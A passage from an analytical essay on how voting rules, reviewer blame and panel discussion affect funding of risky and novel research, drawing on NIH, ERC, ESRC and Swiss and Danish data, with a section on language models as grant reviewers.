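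A veto is much harder to offset. In the last comparison in the table, giving each participant the power to reject a start-up raised the average number of yes votes by 13%. With five independent judges, that would raise the share of start-ups that pass a veto from about 4% to 7%, while a majority rule would approve about 53%. Real votes are not independent, so more start-ups would pass a veto than in this calculation, but a 13% rise in yes votes could not close a gap that large. Draper Fisher Jurvetson's disappointment is therefore a poor reason to expect that removing a veto would change little.

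Two further experiments support the idea that voters infer something from the rule. In one, 401 people voted under a one-vote rule. Those who first wrote about what it would mean if theirs were the only yes approved 10% fewer start-ups than those who wrote about an unrelated topic. In the other, the researchers told 99 executive students that they knew more than their teammates about some start-ups and less about others. The threshold strongly affected votes on the start-ups the students knew less about, but had no detectable effect on votes on those they knew more about.

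That second result is encouraging for a champion rule, because a project's champion is often the judge who knows most about it. Less informed colleagues may become reluctant to vote yes, but a funder needs their votes least. Fewer yes votes may even improve the selection, since Piezunka and Schilke report that lower thresholds made individuals less likely to back failures, though more likely to pass over successes.

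Discussion reduced the adjustment, as Coughlan's argument would suggest. Without discussion, raising the threshold from one vote to three increased average yes votes from 3.76 to 4.84, but when teams talked first, the average rose only from 3.81 to 4.17. This evidence is weaker because the researchers assigned discussion to whole seminar sessions, two with and two without. In all the experiments, participants were supposed to want the same thing, a good result for their team, so the findings provide little evidence about panels whose members want different results.

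### Blame for voting yes

Judges may also worry about their reputations. In the model that Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek (2014), in *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts*, propose, experts lose esteem if they vote for something that fails. Each expert's payoff depends on the panel's decision, the outcome and the expert's own vote:

| Decision and outcome | Expert voted yes | Expert voted no |
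|---|---|---|
| Panel rejects | 0 | 0 |
| Panel approves a success | W | W |
| Panel approves a failure | −(C + K) | −C |

K is the personal cost of blame. A rejection costs nobody any esteem, because nobody learns what the project would have done.

A yes vote does good only when it decides the outcome, which becomes less likely as a panel grows. But an expert who votes for a project that fails is blamed even if it would have passed anyway. Each expert therefore prefers that the others approve good projects and risk the blame.

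In the standard jury model, small amounts of blame don't harm a large panel's decisions, because a large panel with plenty of independent evidence almost never approves a failure. Midjord and colleagues show that this changes if all the experts rely on a body of knowledge that may itself be wrong. Adding experts can't remove the risk of a shared mistake, but it keeps reducing each expert's chance of deciding the outcome. A large enough committee then almost always rejects, however small the blame.

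On panels of the size that funders use, the amount of blame matters a great deal. Suppose a judge values a success at 100 and a failure at −100, and the evidence favours a project but has a 10% chance of being wrong. A deciding yes vote is then worth 80 on average. If the judge values being blamed for a failure at −1, voting for a project that would pass anyway is worth −0.1 on average, so the judge should still vote yes if the chance of deciding the outcome is more than about 1 in 800. If the judge values blame at −40, the chance must be more than about 1 in 20. On a panel of five, the chance will easily exceed 1 in 800 but may not exceed 1 in 20.

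Blame could be that severe in AI safety. Critics can find out who approved a project that helped a company build something dangerous, but probably nobody will ever know if a judge rejected one that would have prevented a disaster. Requiring fewer votes for approval doesn't necessarily help, though. In some cases in the model, requiring more votes makes a committee more likely to approve good innovations, because its members become more willing to vote yes.

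The model's main example is the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration. After the blood pressure drug Posicor was linked to more than 140 deaths, newspapers singled out individual committee members by how they had voted. Midjord and colleagues find that each additional committee member is associated with a 1.3% lower likelihood that a given member votes for approval, which adds up to 30% between the smallest and largest committees in their sample. This estimate comes from a simple regression, so it may partly reflect the agency convening larger committees for more doubtful drugs.

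### What one bad review does

A single critic can also have a lot of influence where no rule grants a veto. In *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?*, Jerrim and de Vries (2020) analysed 4,144 proposals to the UK's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) and 15,047 reviews from 2013 to 2018. They found that one negative review was associated with a fall in the chance of funding from about 55% to about 25%. Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 6, and the council usually rejected those that averaged below 4.5 and sent the rest to a panel. Applicants can answer the reviewers' comments before the panel meets, according to ESRC's *Peer review process*.

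Jerrim and de Vries first compared proposals that had four strong reviews (scores of 5 or 6) with proposals that had three strong reviews and one weak one (3 or less). But the proposals in the second group may have been worse. Applicants could nominate reviewers, who were nearly always generous. Only 4% of nominated reviewers gave a 3 or less, compared with 27% of independent ones. To reduce the problem, the researchers therefore compared proposals with the same number of strong independent reviews, where the remaining review was either a strong one from a nominated reviewer or a weak one from an independent reviewer.

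| Comparison | Funded with no weak review | Funded with one weak review |
|---|---|---|
| Four reviews of any kind | 56% of 202 | 22% of 162 |
| Two strong independent reviews plus one other | 54% of 197 | 27% of 118 |
| Three strong independent reviews plus one other | 55% of 176 | 27% of 44 |

The nominee comparison is clever, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a bad review, because an independent reviewer who gives a low score may have found a real flaw that a friendly nominee would have overlooked or forgiven. The comparisons also combine funding schemes whose success rates ranged from 14% to 38%. Jerrim and de Vries had no record of the panel members' own scores and could not tell whether the council's decisions were right.

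Averaging may explain most of the drop. Three 5s and a 3 average 4.5, while three 6s and a 3 average 5.25. Across all proposals, the council funded 24% of those that averaged between 4.5 and 5, and 35% of those between 5 and 5.25. The 22% success rate for proposals with one weak review out of four is therefore close to the rate expected from their average scores if the panel gave the critic no special weight.

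A formal veto, under which any weak review blocks a proposal, would have been far harsher. The council funded 21% of all proposals, and those with one weak review and otherwise strong ones did about as well. If 27% of reviews are weak and reviewers score independently, about 61% of proposals with three reviewers will receive at least one weak review, and a veto would reject all of them. The true share would be somewhat lower because reviewers agree slightly. But the correlation between their scores was only about 0.2, so a veto would often reject proposals that different reviewers would have let through.

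Discussion could give a critic more influence than averaging does. Buck (2022), in *Reforming Peer Review at NIH*, cites the ESRC result alongside an experiment in which reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing colleagues' low scores than they raised them after seeing high ones. If panel members react the same way, one critic can pull down the other scores before they are averaged.

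## How reviewers score risky and novel proposals

A voting rule can use only the scores that judges give. If all five judges score an unusual project two points too low, their average is also two points too low, and the project may have no champion under a champion rule. Experiments have tested whether reviewers score unusual projects lower or disagree about them more, and the results differ for novelty and risk.

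### Novel proposals and novel papers

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on endocrine disease, and 142 accomplished medical researchers each rated the likely impact of about 15 of them from 1 to 10. The organisers assigned proposals at random and hid the names of applicants and fellow evaluators.

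A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical subject terms. The researchers measured novelty as the share of a proposal's term pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers. Scores fell by about 2.7 points from the least to the most novel proposals. Most of the fall came from the most novel fifth, and a little more novelty raised scores at the low end.

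This finding depends on 689 of the experiment's 2,130 scores. Boudreau and colleagues could not randomly assign novelty, so they had to adjust for the applicant's publication record, the proposal's length and other details that they had only for applicants from the host university. Those applicants submitted 72 proposals, so the most novel fifth contained perhaps 14, a small sample for estimating such a large penalty.

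The result about expertise is firmer, because evaluators were randomly assigned to proposals. Evaluators whose own publications were closest to a proposal's subject scored it about 0.9 points lower than the most distant evaluators did. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists see more faults. Ranking the proposals by their closest evaluators' scores moved the average proposal 32 places out of 150. If every judge must approve a project, the specialist will often be the one who blocks it, and may well be right. Outsiders on an AI safety panel may not be lenient, though, because the factions doubt each other's work.

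Journals, by contrast, seem to favor novelty. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, studied about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physical science journals. They counted a manuscript as novel if it cited journals that researchers rarely cite together. The journals accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and the average acceptance rate was 32%.

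Most of this preference came from editors. Across the journals with review data, reviewers showed no clear preference for or against novel manuscripts. Editors were 5.6 percentage points more likely to send the most novel fifth of manuscripts out for review than the least novel. Among manuscripts with equally favourable reviews, they were 7 points more likely to accept the most novel fifth, and 18 points more likely at *Cell*. So the study is good evidence that reviewers are not generally hostile to novelty, but weak evidence that they like it.

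The data also leave out many rejected manuscripts, because Teplitskiy and colleagues could include one only if they found it published elsewhere. They could not match 46% of *Cell*'s rejected submissions to a published paper. If novel manuscripts are more likely than others to be missing after a rejection, the true advantage is smaller than 5.9 points.

### Why proposals and papers may fare differently

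Grant panels judge research before it is done, while journals judge it afterward. Teplitskiy and colleagues draw on a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which this difference alone can reverse how unbiased reviewers rank two ideas. Suppose reviewers think a surprising idea has a 5% chance of being true and would be worth 10 units if it were, while a conventional idea has a 90% chance and would be worth 1 unit. Before the research is done, the surprising idea has an expected value of 0.5 units and the conventional one 0.9, so a grant panel prefers the conventional idea. If both turn out to be true, a journal prefers the surprising one because it is worth 10 units rather than 1.

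Selection could widen the difference. A bad novel idea can reach a grant panel, but it is often abandoned before anyone writes a paper about it. A journal that favors novel manuscripts may therefore be responding to the quality of the ideas that remain. Teplitskiy and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the grant studies, where an apparent penalty on novelty may be a penalty on weak ideas if novel ideas are weaker on average at the proposal stage.

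The two studies also measure novelty differently. A proposal can join two medical concepts for the first time and still cite the usual journals, which would make it novel by the first measure and ordinary by the second. Even so, reviewers or editors in both studies seem to have liked novelty with a familiar base. Manuscripts fared best at the journals when they combined a few unusual pairs of references with a mostly conventional list. At the medical school, scores rose with novelty before they fell, possibly because the most novel proposals lacked a familiar base.

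An AI safety funder is mostly in the position of the grant panel. A theorist who asks for two years to develop a new account of what goals are has no results to show, so the journal evidence is little reassurance. It is more reassuring for an applicant with a working prototype.

In the grant study, Boudreau and colleagues found no wider spread of scores for the most novel proposals. In the journal study, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed about equally at every level of novelty. A unanimity rule at the medical school would still reject more of the novel proposals because their scores were lower, but not because reviewers were more divided over them. These findings count against a simple argument against consensus, that novel ideas fail because they split the panel.

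### How weaknesses outweigh strengths

Risk seems to divide reviewers. In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) recruited 605 experienced reviewers, nearly all of whom had served on NIH panels. Each read two short summaries of an imaginary grant proposal, written as if a colleague were presenting it to the panel. One summary described a proposal with no weaknesses. The other added a risk about the investigator, the research approach or both. According to *Assessment of Grant Peer Reviewers' Tolerance for Risk in Research Proposals*, a short account of the same study, the investigator risk was little experience leading independent research, and the approach risk was a lack of pilot studies.

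The researchers described the project's innovation the same way in every version, so the experiment tests reactions to risk, not to novelty. Sixty-five percent of reviewers scored the version with the investigator risk worse than the flawless one, and the share was 79% for the approach risk and 88% for both. In the statistical model, the odds of a worse overall score were 15, 22 and 36 times as high, respectively. Those ratios are very imprecise (the first could plausibly be anything from 3 to 66), and the model lets the effect of risk vary with reviewers' other scores, so the percentages are a better guide.

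Reviewers also gave less weight to innovation and significance when a proposal carried a risk, but their scores for the approach predicted the overall score in every version. Gallo and Schmaling conclude that risks dominate strengths, but their design favours that conclusion. They varied the risks but not the size of the possible benefit, and they described the risks more concretely. Their summary described how toxicity in the first stage would prevent the later stages, but described the benefit only as high potential for translation into treatments. Reviewers might have been more willing to accept the risk if the benefit had been described in as much detail.

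Reviewers' scores varied more for the riskier versions, which would make consensus vetting especially hard on risky work. Part of this difference may come from the scoring scale. Most reviewers scored the flawless proposal near the top, where scores have little room to vary, so almost any weakness would have increased the spread.

In *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?*, Krieger and Nanda (2021) studied how people chose between real projects at a large drug company. The company ran an internal competition for breakthrough ideas and narrowed 165 applications to 12. As each team presented, audience members, mostly company scientists, scored the project from 1 to 5 on its transformational potential, breadth, feasibility, time to a prototype and team. The 141 participants gave 503 evaluations. At the end of a session, 61 participants divided an imaginary $100 among the session's four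 projects, with their own weighted scores in front of them.

The organisers had told participants to give transformational potential three times the weight of breadth or timescale, and to give feasibility and team twice that of breadth or timescale. When participants allocated the money, they departed from those weights and gave projects with uneven scores less than their own scores implied. Most of these projects were strong on potential impact and weak on execution. If a participant gave a project 5 for transformational potential and 1 for timescale, the estimates imply an allocation about $9.50 lower than the weighted scores predicted, a shortfall equal to 38% of the average allocation of $25.

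The money was imaginary, and Krieger and Nanda have no data on the projects' outcomes. The company's real selection panel chose three of the audience's four favourites, but its fourth choice ranked ninth on the audience's overall scores and third on transformational potential. The panel was small and responsible for finding breakthroughs, so it may have been more willing than the audience to overlook weaknesses, but the evidence for this is a single project.

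Buck worried that in panel discussions, low scores would influence other reviewers more than high ones. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2021), Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues tested this in two medical grant competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, evaluators saw a range of scores that the researchers had invented but attributed to other reviewers, and could then change their own. Evaluators who saw lower scores reduced their own by 0.76 points on average, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45.

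This comparison is not quite fair, because evaluators who first gave a very high score could see lower scores but not higher ones, and also had more room to lower their own. Lane and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with evaluators whose first scores were in the middle of the scale and who could have seen either higher or lower scores.

| Evaluations compared | Number | Fall after seeing lower scores | Rise after seeing higher scores |
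|---|---|---|---|
| All | 723 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Middle scores only | 430 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Middle scores, matched on the original score | 430 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Middle scores, same evaluator on different proposals | 305 | 0.91 | 0.51 |

The gap almost disappears in the second row and is well within sampling error. It returns when each evaluator is compared with themselves, but that sample is smaller. Bad news probably weighs more than good news, but this is less certain than the headline figures make it look.

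Evaluators' written comments suggest a reason. Those who saw lower scores usually went back to the proposal to look for faults they had missed, while those who saw higher scores more often wrote that they trusted their first judgment.

Sharing scores also narrowed their spread. In the first competition, the typical spread of scores for a proposal fell from 2.18 to 1.92 points when the invented scores happened to match those other reviewers had actually given. By the formula for the lowest of five independent scores, that narrowing alone would raise the expected lowest score by 0.3 points and reduce the expected highest score by the same amount. After reviewers see each other's scores, a divisive project may do slightly better under a unanimity rule, unless the average falls by more than 0.3 points, but it does worse under a champion rule because its champion becomes less enthusiastic. A funder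 who relies on champions therefore has a good reason to collect scores before reviewers share them.

### Bias or a correct judgment

A low score is biased only if the proposal deserved a higher one. Nobody in these four experiments knew what the proposals were worth, so the size of a penalty doesn't show whether it was biased.

In Gallo and Schmaling's experiment, reviewers were right to score the risky proposal somewhat lower than the flawless one, because it promised the same benefit with less chance of delivering it. The experiment cannot show whether they lowered the score too much.

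The drug company's scientists may also have had good reason to depart from the organisers' instructions. If potential and feasibility count equally, a weighted average ranks a project that scores 5 for potential and 1 for feasibility level with one that scores 3 on both. But a project's expected value is its impact multiplied by its chance of success. If the scores were literal quantities, the balanced project would win, with 3 × 3 = 9 against 5 × 1 = 5. If a 5 for potential instead means ten times the impact of a 3, as it might in a field with heavy-tailed returns, the uneven project wins with 10 × 3 × 1 = 30. The five-point scores don't show which of these the scientists had in mind. The study does show that they departed from the instructions, so a funder cannot get bolder choices just by announcing that it wants them.

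Other findings are harder to defend as sound judgment. Gallo and Schmaling's reviewers gave the research environment worse scores when the proposal carried a risk, although the text about the environment had not changed. The risk apparently lowered their opinion of the rest of the proposal. This kind of error would make a panel too harsh on a project with one conspicuous flaw, such as a safety proposal from a brilliant researcher who has never managed a team.

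Boudreau and colleagues suspect that the novelty penalty at the medical school arose because evaluators misjudge ideas outside the existing body of research. They accept that novel proposals may have had worse prospects on average, but object that riskier proposals should also have received more varied scores. That objection is not convincing, because evaluators can agree that a project is unlikely to succeed, so either explanation remains possible.

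Some of the penalty might arise because the evaluators had to rate a proposal's impact. The most likely impact of a long shot is close to zero, even if its expected value is high. An evaluator who gives it a low score may have described the most likely result correctly, but the funder would be wrong to treat that score as an expected value.

Researchers have offered several explanations for the bias against novel proposals. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) mentions reviewers' preoccupation with feasibility and their difficulty in understanding ideas far from their own work. The experiments fit the first explanation better. If unfamiliarity caused the penalty, evaluators from distant fields should have marked novel proposals down most, but Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that they did. Self-interest did not seem to be the cause either, since evaluators were not especially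 hostile to novel proposals in their own area, where a rival's success might have threatened them.

A better test would follow projects after the decision. If reviewers undervalue novelty, then among projects that only just get funded, the novel ones should do better on average than the conventional ones, because they got funded despite an unfair deduction from their scores. If the deduction was fair, the two groups should do about equally well. This test requires scores and later results for the same projects, which large funders such as the NIH and the ERC can collect.

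### Language models as reviewers

Even a modest deduction matters more as competition for grants increases. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that applications to UK Research and Innovation, the UK's main public research funder, have nearly doubled since 2017, and the award rate has fallen from 36% to 19%. If scores follow a normal distribution and novel proposals score half a standard deviation lower than ordinary ones, a pass mark that lets through 36% of ordinary proposals would let through 20% of novel ones. Raising the pass mark to let through 19% of ordinary proposals would let through only 8% of novel ones. A novel proposal's chances would fall from a little over half those of an ordinary proposal to well under half.

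The same flood of applications makes it tempting to let language models do some of the reviewing. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports that at least one funder already uses them to reduce the workload. Sandström and Thelwall compared several models' scores for grant applications with those of expert reviewers. The best result, from a model given only titles and summaries, was a rank correlation of 0.33, about 56% of the correlation between two reviewers. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the best model agreed with individual reviewers slightly less than they agreed with one another.

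Agreement with human reviewers is a doubtful target for a model if those reviewers undervalue novelty, because the model would learn to undervalue it too. Researchers have already trained a model to match scientists' judgments. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), they invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints to judge research ideas that language models had derived from their own papers. Existing models predicted the scientists' ratings poorly. A small model trained on those ratings did up to 27% better and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. It presumably also learned any bias the scientists had against particular kinds of ideas.

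*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compares human reviews of 1,441 machine learning conference papers with reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which was not trained specifically for reviewing. The human reviewers put more emphasis on novelty and clarity, and the model put more on empirical rigour and implementation. The model also gave weak papers inflated ratings. A model like this might be less likely to mark down a strange idea, but it would also be less likely to flag a competent proposal that repeats old work.

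The wording of a proposal could also affect its score. *When AI reviews science* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote papers in more tentative language, and an AI referee's scores fell by 0.39 points on average. An honest applicant with a speculative idea has to write tentatively, so this tendency would hurt the proposals that a funder looking for long shots wants to see. In the same work, a label suggesting a low-prestige institution lowered a paper's score by 0.72 points, while a high-prestige label raised it by 0.25. Independent researchers, who are fairly common in AI safety, would have reason to worry about that.

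These results may not hold for the strongest current models. Gemma 3 27b, which produced Sandström and Thelwall's best correlation, and GPT-5-mini are both small models that newer ones have overtaken. Even with better models, researchers will still have difficulty deciding what to test. The UK study planted known faults in real proposals and measured how reliably models found them. That is a sensible way to check for carelessness, but a model could find every fault and still fail to recognise an exceptional idea. Testing whether models recognise such ideas is harder, because adding one to a proposal is much more difficult than adding a fault.

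Even labelling reviewers' remarks about novelty is unreliable. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) extracts such remarks from reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. In one case the extracted label was negative, but a human annotator read the remark as positive. In two others, the annotator thought the remark was not about novelty.

Applicants will also adapt to what the models score highly. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) presents a model in which authors and AI reviewers adjust to each other, and under some conditions the reviewers' choices reinforce the authors' habits. If many funders used the same few models, a shared bias against tentative or unusual proposals could spread from one funder's decisions to applications across the field. Human reviewers have shared biases too, but an applicant rejected by one panel can at least hope that the next has different members.

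## What NIH and ERC funding records show

The records of large public funders show who receives money and what they do with it, which reviewer experiments cannot. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 27% of American biomedical research funding in 2012. The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 with the motto "high risk/high gain". Neither agency requires its reviewers to be unanimous, so their records are evidence about panel review in general and only indirect evidence about consensus vetting.

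NIH sends each proposal to a study section, a standing committee of scientists, which scores it. The agency's 27 institutes and centres then fund proposals in order of score until the money runs out, although directors may depart from the order (Azoulay and Greenblatt, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, 2025). Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader write in *Choose Your Moments* (2023) that such agencies typically rely on a simple average of reviewers' scores. Averaging gives no reviewer a veto, but NIH funded only 16% of applications for new grants of its main type in 2015, so few proposals could receive a very bad score from one reviewer and still be funded.

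The ERC comes closer to consensus. *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) describes how it worked from 2007 to 2013. Its 25 panels each had a chair and 12 to 16 members. Members first scored short proposals and CVs, and let a little over 20% through. They then read the full proposals with comments from outside specialists, usually five to eight, and funded about half of those proposals. Panels could choose how to decide, and most tried to reach agreement through discussion. A lone objector had no formal right to block a project but could presumably make agreement hard to reach.

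### Riskier grants and renewal at NIH

Azoulay and Greenblatt tested whether NIH grants for riskier research were renewed less often. They analysed 103,164 cycles of R01 grants, the standard NIH award for a scientist who runs a laboratory, from 1980 to 2015. When a cycle ends, the scientist can compete for another, and about 45% of cycles led to a renewal.

In the latest revision of the paper, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk taking as a scientist's choice, made beforehand, to commit effort to a project whose possible results are more widely spread, less well understood or less well charted than those of the alternatives. This definition is broader than outcome variance, and no single number captures it, so the study uses four measures, all based on papers that acknowledge the grant. The table shows how the likelihood of renewal for the riskiest and safest tenths of grants differs, in percentage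 points, from that for the grants in between.

| Measure | A grant scores high when | Riskiest tenth | Safest tenth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | its most and least cited papers are far apart | −4.4 | +5.1 | 9.5 |
| Disruptiveness | later papers cite its most disruptive paper but ignore the work that paper built on | −2.2 | +8.9 | 11.1 |
| Changing direction | its papers pair subject terms that the investigator had not paired in the previous five years | −2.8 | +4.1 | 6.9 |
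| Standing apart | its papers pair subject terms that no other grant in the same institute and study section paired that year | −1.3 | +2.7 | 4.0 |

These figures come from the February 2025 text, and the revision also reports markedly lower renewal on all four measures. They adjust for the investigator's age, citations and earlier funding, the institution's funding, the year and the study section, among other things. An earlier summary, Azoulay's *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding* (2023), gave larger gaps for changing direction (7.7 points) and standing apart (6.1), so those two estimates depend somewhat on how the researchers do the analysis.

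On every measure, the safest tenth of grants gains more than the riskiest tenth loses. The difference is largest for disruptiveness, where the most disruptive grants did better than those just below them. The records are therefore at least as consistent with a system that rewards dependable work as with one that punishes boldness. The riskiest grants also won renewal fairly often, roughly 41% to 44% of the time depending on the measure. This system disfavors risky grants, but it excludes far fewer of them than a strict unanimity rule can, since such a rule can shut out nearly all of them.

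The penalty for risk can add up over a career, though. By the first measure, the chance of renewal is about 42% for the riskiest tenth of programmes and 51.5% for the safest. If those chances held, 7% of the riskiest programmes and 14% of the safest would be renewed three times in a row. Azoulay and Greenblatt found no sign that the penalty shrinks at later renewals.

### What the renewal figures leave open

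The data are observational, and Azoulay and Greenblatt do not claim that risk taking itself caused the lower renewal rates. Under their measure of extreme outcomes, a grant with three papers at the 95th, 50th and 5th percentiles of citations counts as far riskier than one with papers at the 95th, 90th and 85th, but a committee could prefer the second grant simply because all of its papers were good. Controlling for the number of papers and the standing of the journals shrinks some of the gaps but does not remove them. Azoulay and Greenblatt also calculate that unmeasured differences between grants would have to matter more than the measured ones to fully explain the results.

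Azoulay wrote in 2023 that nobody had validated these measures of risk against outside evidence, such as experts' opinions of which projects were risky. The measures also describe the risk a scientist took in the last cycle, but the committee is judging a proposal for the next one. A scientist whose risky project failed may propose a more cautious one the next time.

Some investigators may never have applied for renewal, and the public data do not separate them from those NIH turned down. They are probably a minority. In 2015, NIH funded 34.5% of renewal applications, and 35.9% of the grants in the sample were renewed. If many scientists had let their grants lapse, the share of grants renewed should have been well below the share of applications funded.

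A larger gap is that the study covers only grants NIH had already funded once. If reviewers also mark down risky proposals at the first application, the scientists who propose the riskiest work never enter the data, and the true penalty is larger than the table shows. Azoulay and Greenblatt treat their estimates as a lower bound for this reason. That is plausible, but it assumes that first-time reviewers penalize risk as renewal reviewers do. The records also describe an older system. According to *The Quiet Attack On Science*, by the advocacy group 27 UNIHTED, NIH has changed its review procedures repeatedly since January 2025.

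### Whether NIH was too cautious

A funder should renew risky grants less often if they are worse than safer ones. Azoulay and Greenblatt offer two reasons to think that NIH renewed risky grants less often than their quality justified.

If committees hold risky work to a higher standard, the risky grants they renew should turn out better than the safe ones they renew. On all four measures, patents cited papers from the riskier renewed grants more often. For extreme outcomes, the pattern reversed once the researchers controlled for how productive the first grant cycle had been.

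This comparison would favour risky grants even if every grant faced the same standard. Suppose that safe grants are worth from 5 to 7 units, risky ones are worth from 0 to 12, and a committee that judges perfectly renews every grant worth more than 6. It renews half of each group, but the safe grants it renews are worth 6.5 on average and the risky ones 9, because the best risky grants are worth more than the best safe ones. NIH staff can see average scores, including those of rejected applications, so they could instead compare grants that only just passed. Nobody can use the archive to find out whether disagreement between reviewers caused good proposals to be rejected, because NIH destroys the individual scores to protect reviewers' confidentiality.

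The other reason is that the penalty is larger for new investigators and tends to be larger for more novel research, while it seems to be smaller for members of the national academies. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that a sensible funder would be most tolerant where it knows least, because it learns more from attempts in unfamiliar areas. But a committee that knows little about a scientist also has good reason to give the latest results more weight. The average investigator in the sample began a cycle with 56 earlier publications, so one failed project is much weaker evidence about that person than about someone with four. Penalizing newcomers more may therefore be a reasonable way to judge scientists but a poor way to explore new areas.

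### Novel applicants at the ERC

The ERC evidence is about novelty, which Veugelers and colleagues used as a stand-in for risk in their 2022 working paper. They changed "risky" to "novel" in the title of the published version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025). The distinction matters because Azoulay and Greenblatt found that novelty was associated with higher renewal at NIH, and risk with lower renewal, by about the same amount. Novel work can also be low-risk. For example, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's idea that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers was novel, but they could test it fairly directly.

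Veugelers and colleagues measured the novelty of applicants' earlier papers because they had no access to the text of ERC proposals or to panel scores. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list paired two journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Pairs of less similar journals raised the score more, with similarity judged by which other journals researchers usually cite alongside each one. The study classed applicants as highly novel if, in the five years before applying, they had published at least one paper in the top 1% for novelty in its field and year. The sample covered 10,036 applications from 2007 to 2013, of which 8,717 came from people with publications in that period.

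Highly novel applicants were less likely to win grants. The penalty also applied among applicants who had published very highly cited papers, so a lack of past success does not explain it. It was larger for early-career applicants and for those outside top institutions. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) add in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda* that early-career applicants at top institutions did not face this penalty. Panels seem to have tolerated unusual work from people or institutions they already trusted.

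One likely cause, which has little to do with consensus, is how panels screened applications. Each panel had 100 to 200 to get through in the first stage, and members often looked up applicants' citation counts and the standing of the journals they had published in. Highly novel papers tend to appear in less prestigious journals and take longer to collect citations. A senior scientist's novel paper from ten years ago has had time to become famous, but one that a young scientist published two years ago may look like a failure. This would penalize novelty mainly among young applicants, even if no panel member disliked it or disagreed with a colleague about it.

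Panel culture may also have contributed. The ERC told its panels that its mission was to fund high-risk, high-gain research, but one panel member later warned that applicants should not be fooled by the slogan and should "not forget the feasibility aspects". Similarly, the drug company's scientists in Krieger and Nanda's study were told to put potential first but departed from that instruction.

Winning a grant also did little to make scientists' work more novel. ERC grants last up to five years and average about €2 million, which should let scientists take on projects that might fail. Veugelers and colleagues compared how the novelty of winners' and losers' papers changed after they applied. They found no significant effect for established scientists. Early-career winners' papers became more novel relative to those of applicants who had reached the second stage and lost, but part of that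 difference arose because the losers did less novel work than before. If the share of winners publishing highly novel papers stayed at 10% and the losers' share fell from 10% to 7%, this method would show a gain of three points even though the winners had not changed. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the losers had learned that novel work is not rewarded. Five years may also be too short for a new line of research to show up in publications.

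The ERC's stated aim has since moved closer to its panels' practice. Its founding mission statement made scientific excellence the only criterion but specifically encouraged high-risk, high-gain proposals. By September 2021, the ERC had dropped that encouragement from the statement on its website, and only excellence remained. This was before the working paper appeared, so the change was not a response to it. Veugelers and colleagues describe the formal mandate as unchanged. Their criticism is partly an insider's, since Veugelers sat on the ERC's governing Scientific Council from 2013 to 2018.

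### Switzerland and Denmark

A smaller Swiss study, *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021), has data that the ERC study lacked, on evaluators' scores and on scientists who never applied. It examined SINERGIA, a programme that funds teams of established researchers and aims to promote breakthroughs. From 2008 to 2012, the programme received 255 applications and funded 114. Outside reviewers rated each proposal, then an internal committee gave it a final grade from 1 to 6. The programme funded every proposal graded 5 or 6, 34 of the 43 graded 4, and none graded 3 or below.

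Ayoubi and colleagues counted scientists as novel if, in the previous three years, they had published a paper that paired two journals for the first time and at least twenty later papers had repeated the pairing. The second condition screens out combinations that were merely odd. The study compared applicants with 15,121 active scientists in Switzerland who never applied, and found that novel scientists were more likely to apply. But applications that a novel scientist led, or that had more novel scientists on the team, received lower grades and won less often. Other researchers had taken up these scientists' unusual combinations, so poor ideas are a less convincing explanation for the worse results. However, evaluators could not have known about all of the later uptake, and the study's 255 applications are a small sample for separating the effect of novelty from the effects of seniority,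 field and past success.

The most direct evidence about panel discussion comes from Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, where reviewers score proposals alone before a panel meets. Franzoni and Veugelers summarise an analysis, which Franzoni also worked on, of ten years of the foundation's decisions. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar average scores. After the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win funding than conventional ones with the same average score in the same call. The foundation funded 21.4% of proposals, so the chance of funding was about 7–9% lower for novel proposals in relative terms.

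This is what one would expect if seeking agreement works against unusual projects, because the penalty appeared only at the stage where people had to agree. But the effect is small, and panel members know things that an average score leaves out, so they may have spotted problems that the separate reviewers missed.

### Why novelty pays at some stages and not at others

The studies appear to contradict each other on novelty. When they are sorted by how they measured novelty and by what the reviewers saw, the stage of review seems to matter more than the measure. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted pairs of medical subject terms that had first appeared in the literature within the previous three years, whereas the ERC and Swiss studies used pairs of cited journals.

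| Measure of novelty | Reviewers judge work not yet done | Reviewers see results |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs of subject terms | Lower scores at the medical school (Boudreau and colleagues) | More renewals at NIH (Azoulay and Greenblatt) |
| New or unusual pairs of cited journals | Fewer awards at the ERC and SINERGIA (Veugelers and colleagues; Ayoubi and colleagues) | More acceptances at journals (Teplitskiy and colleagues) |

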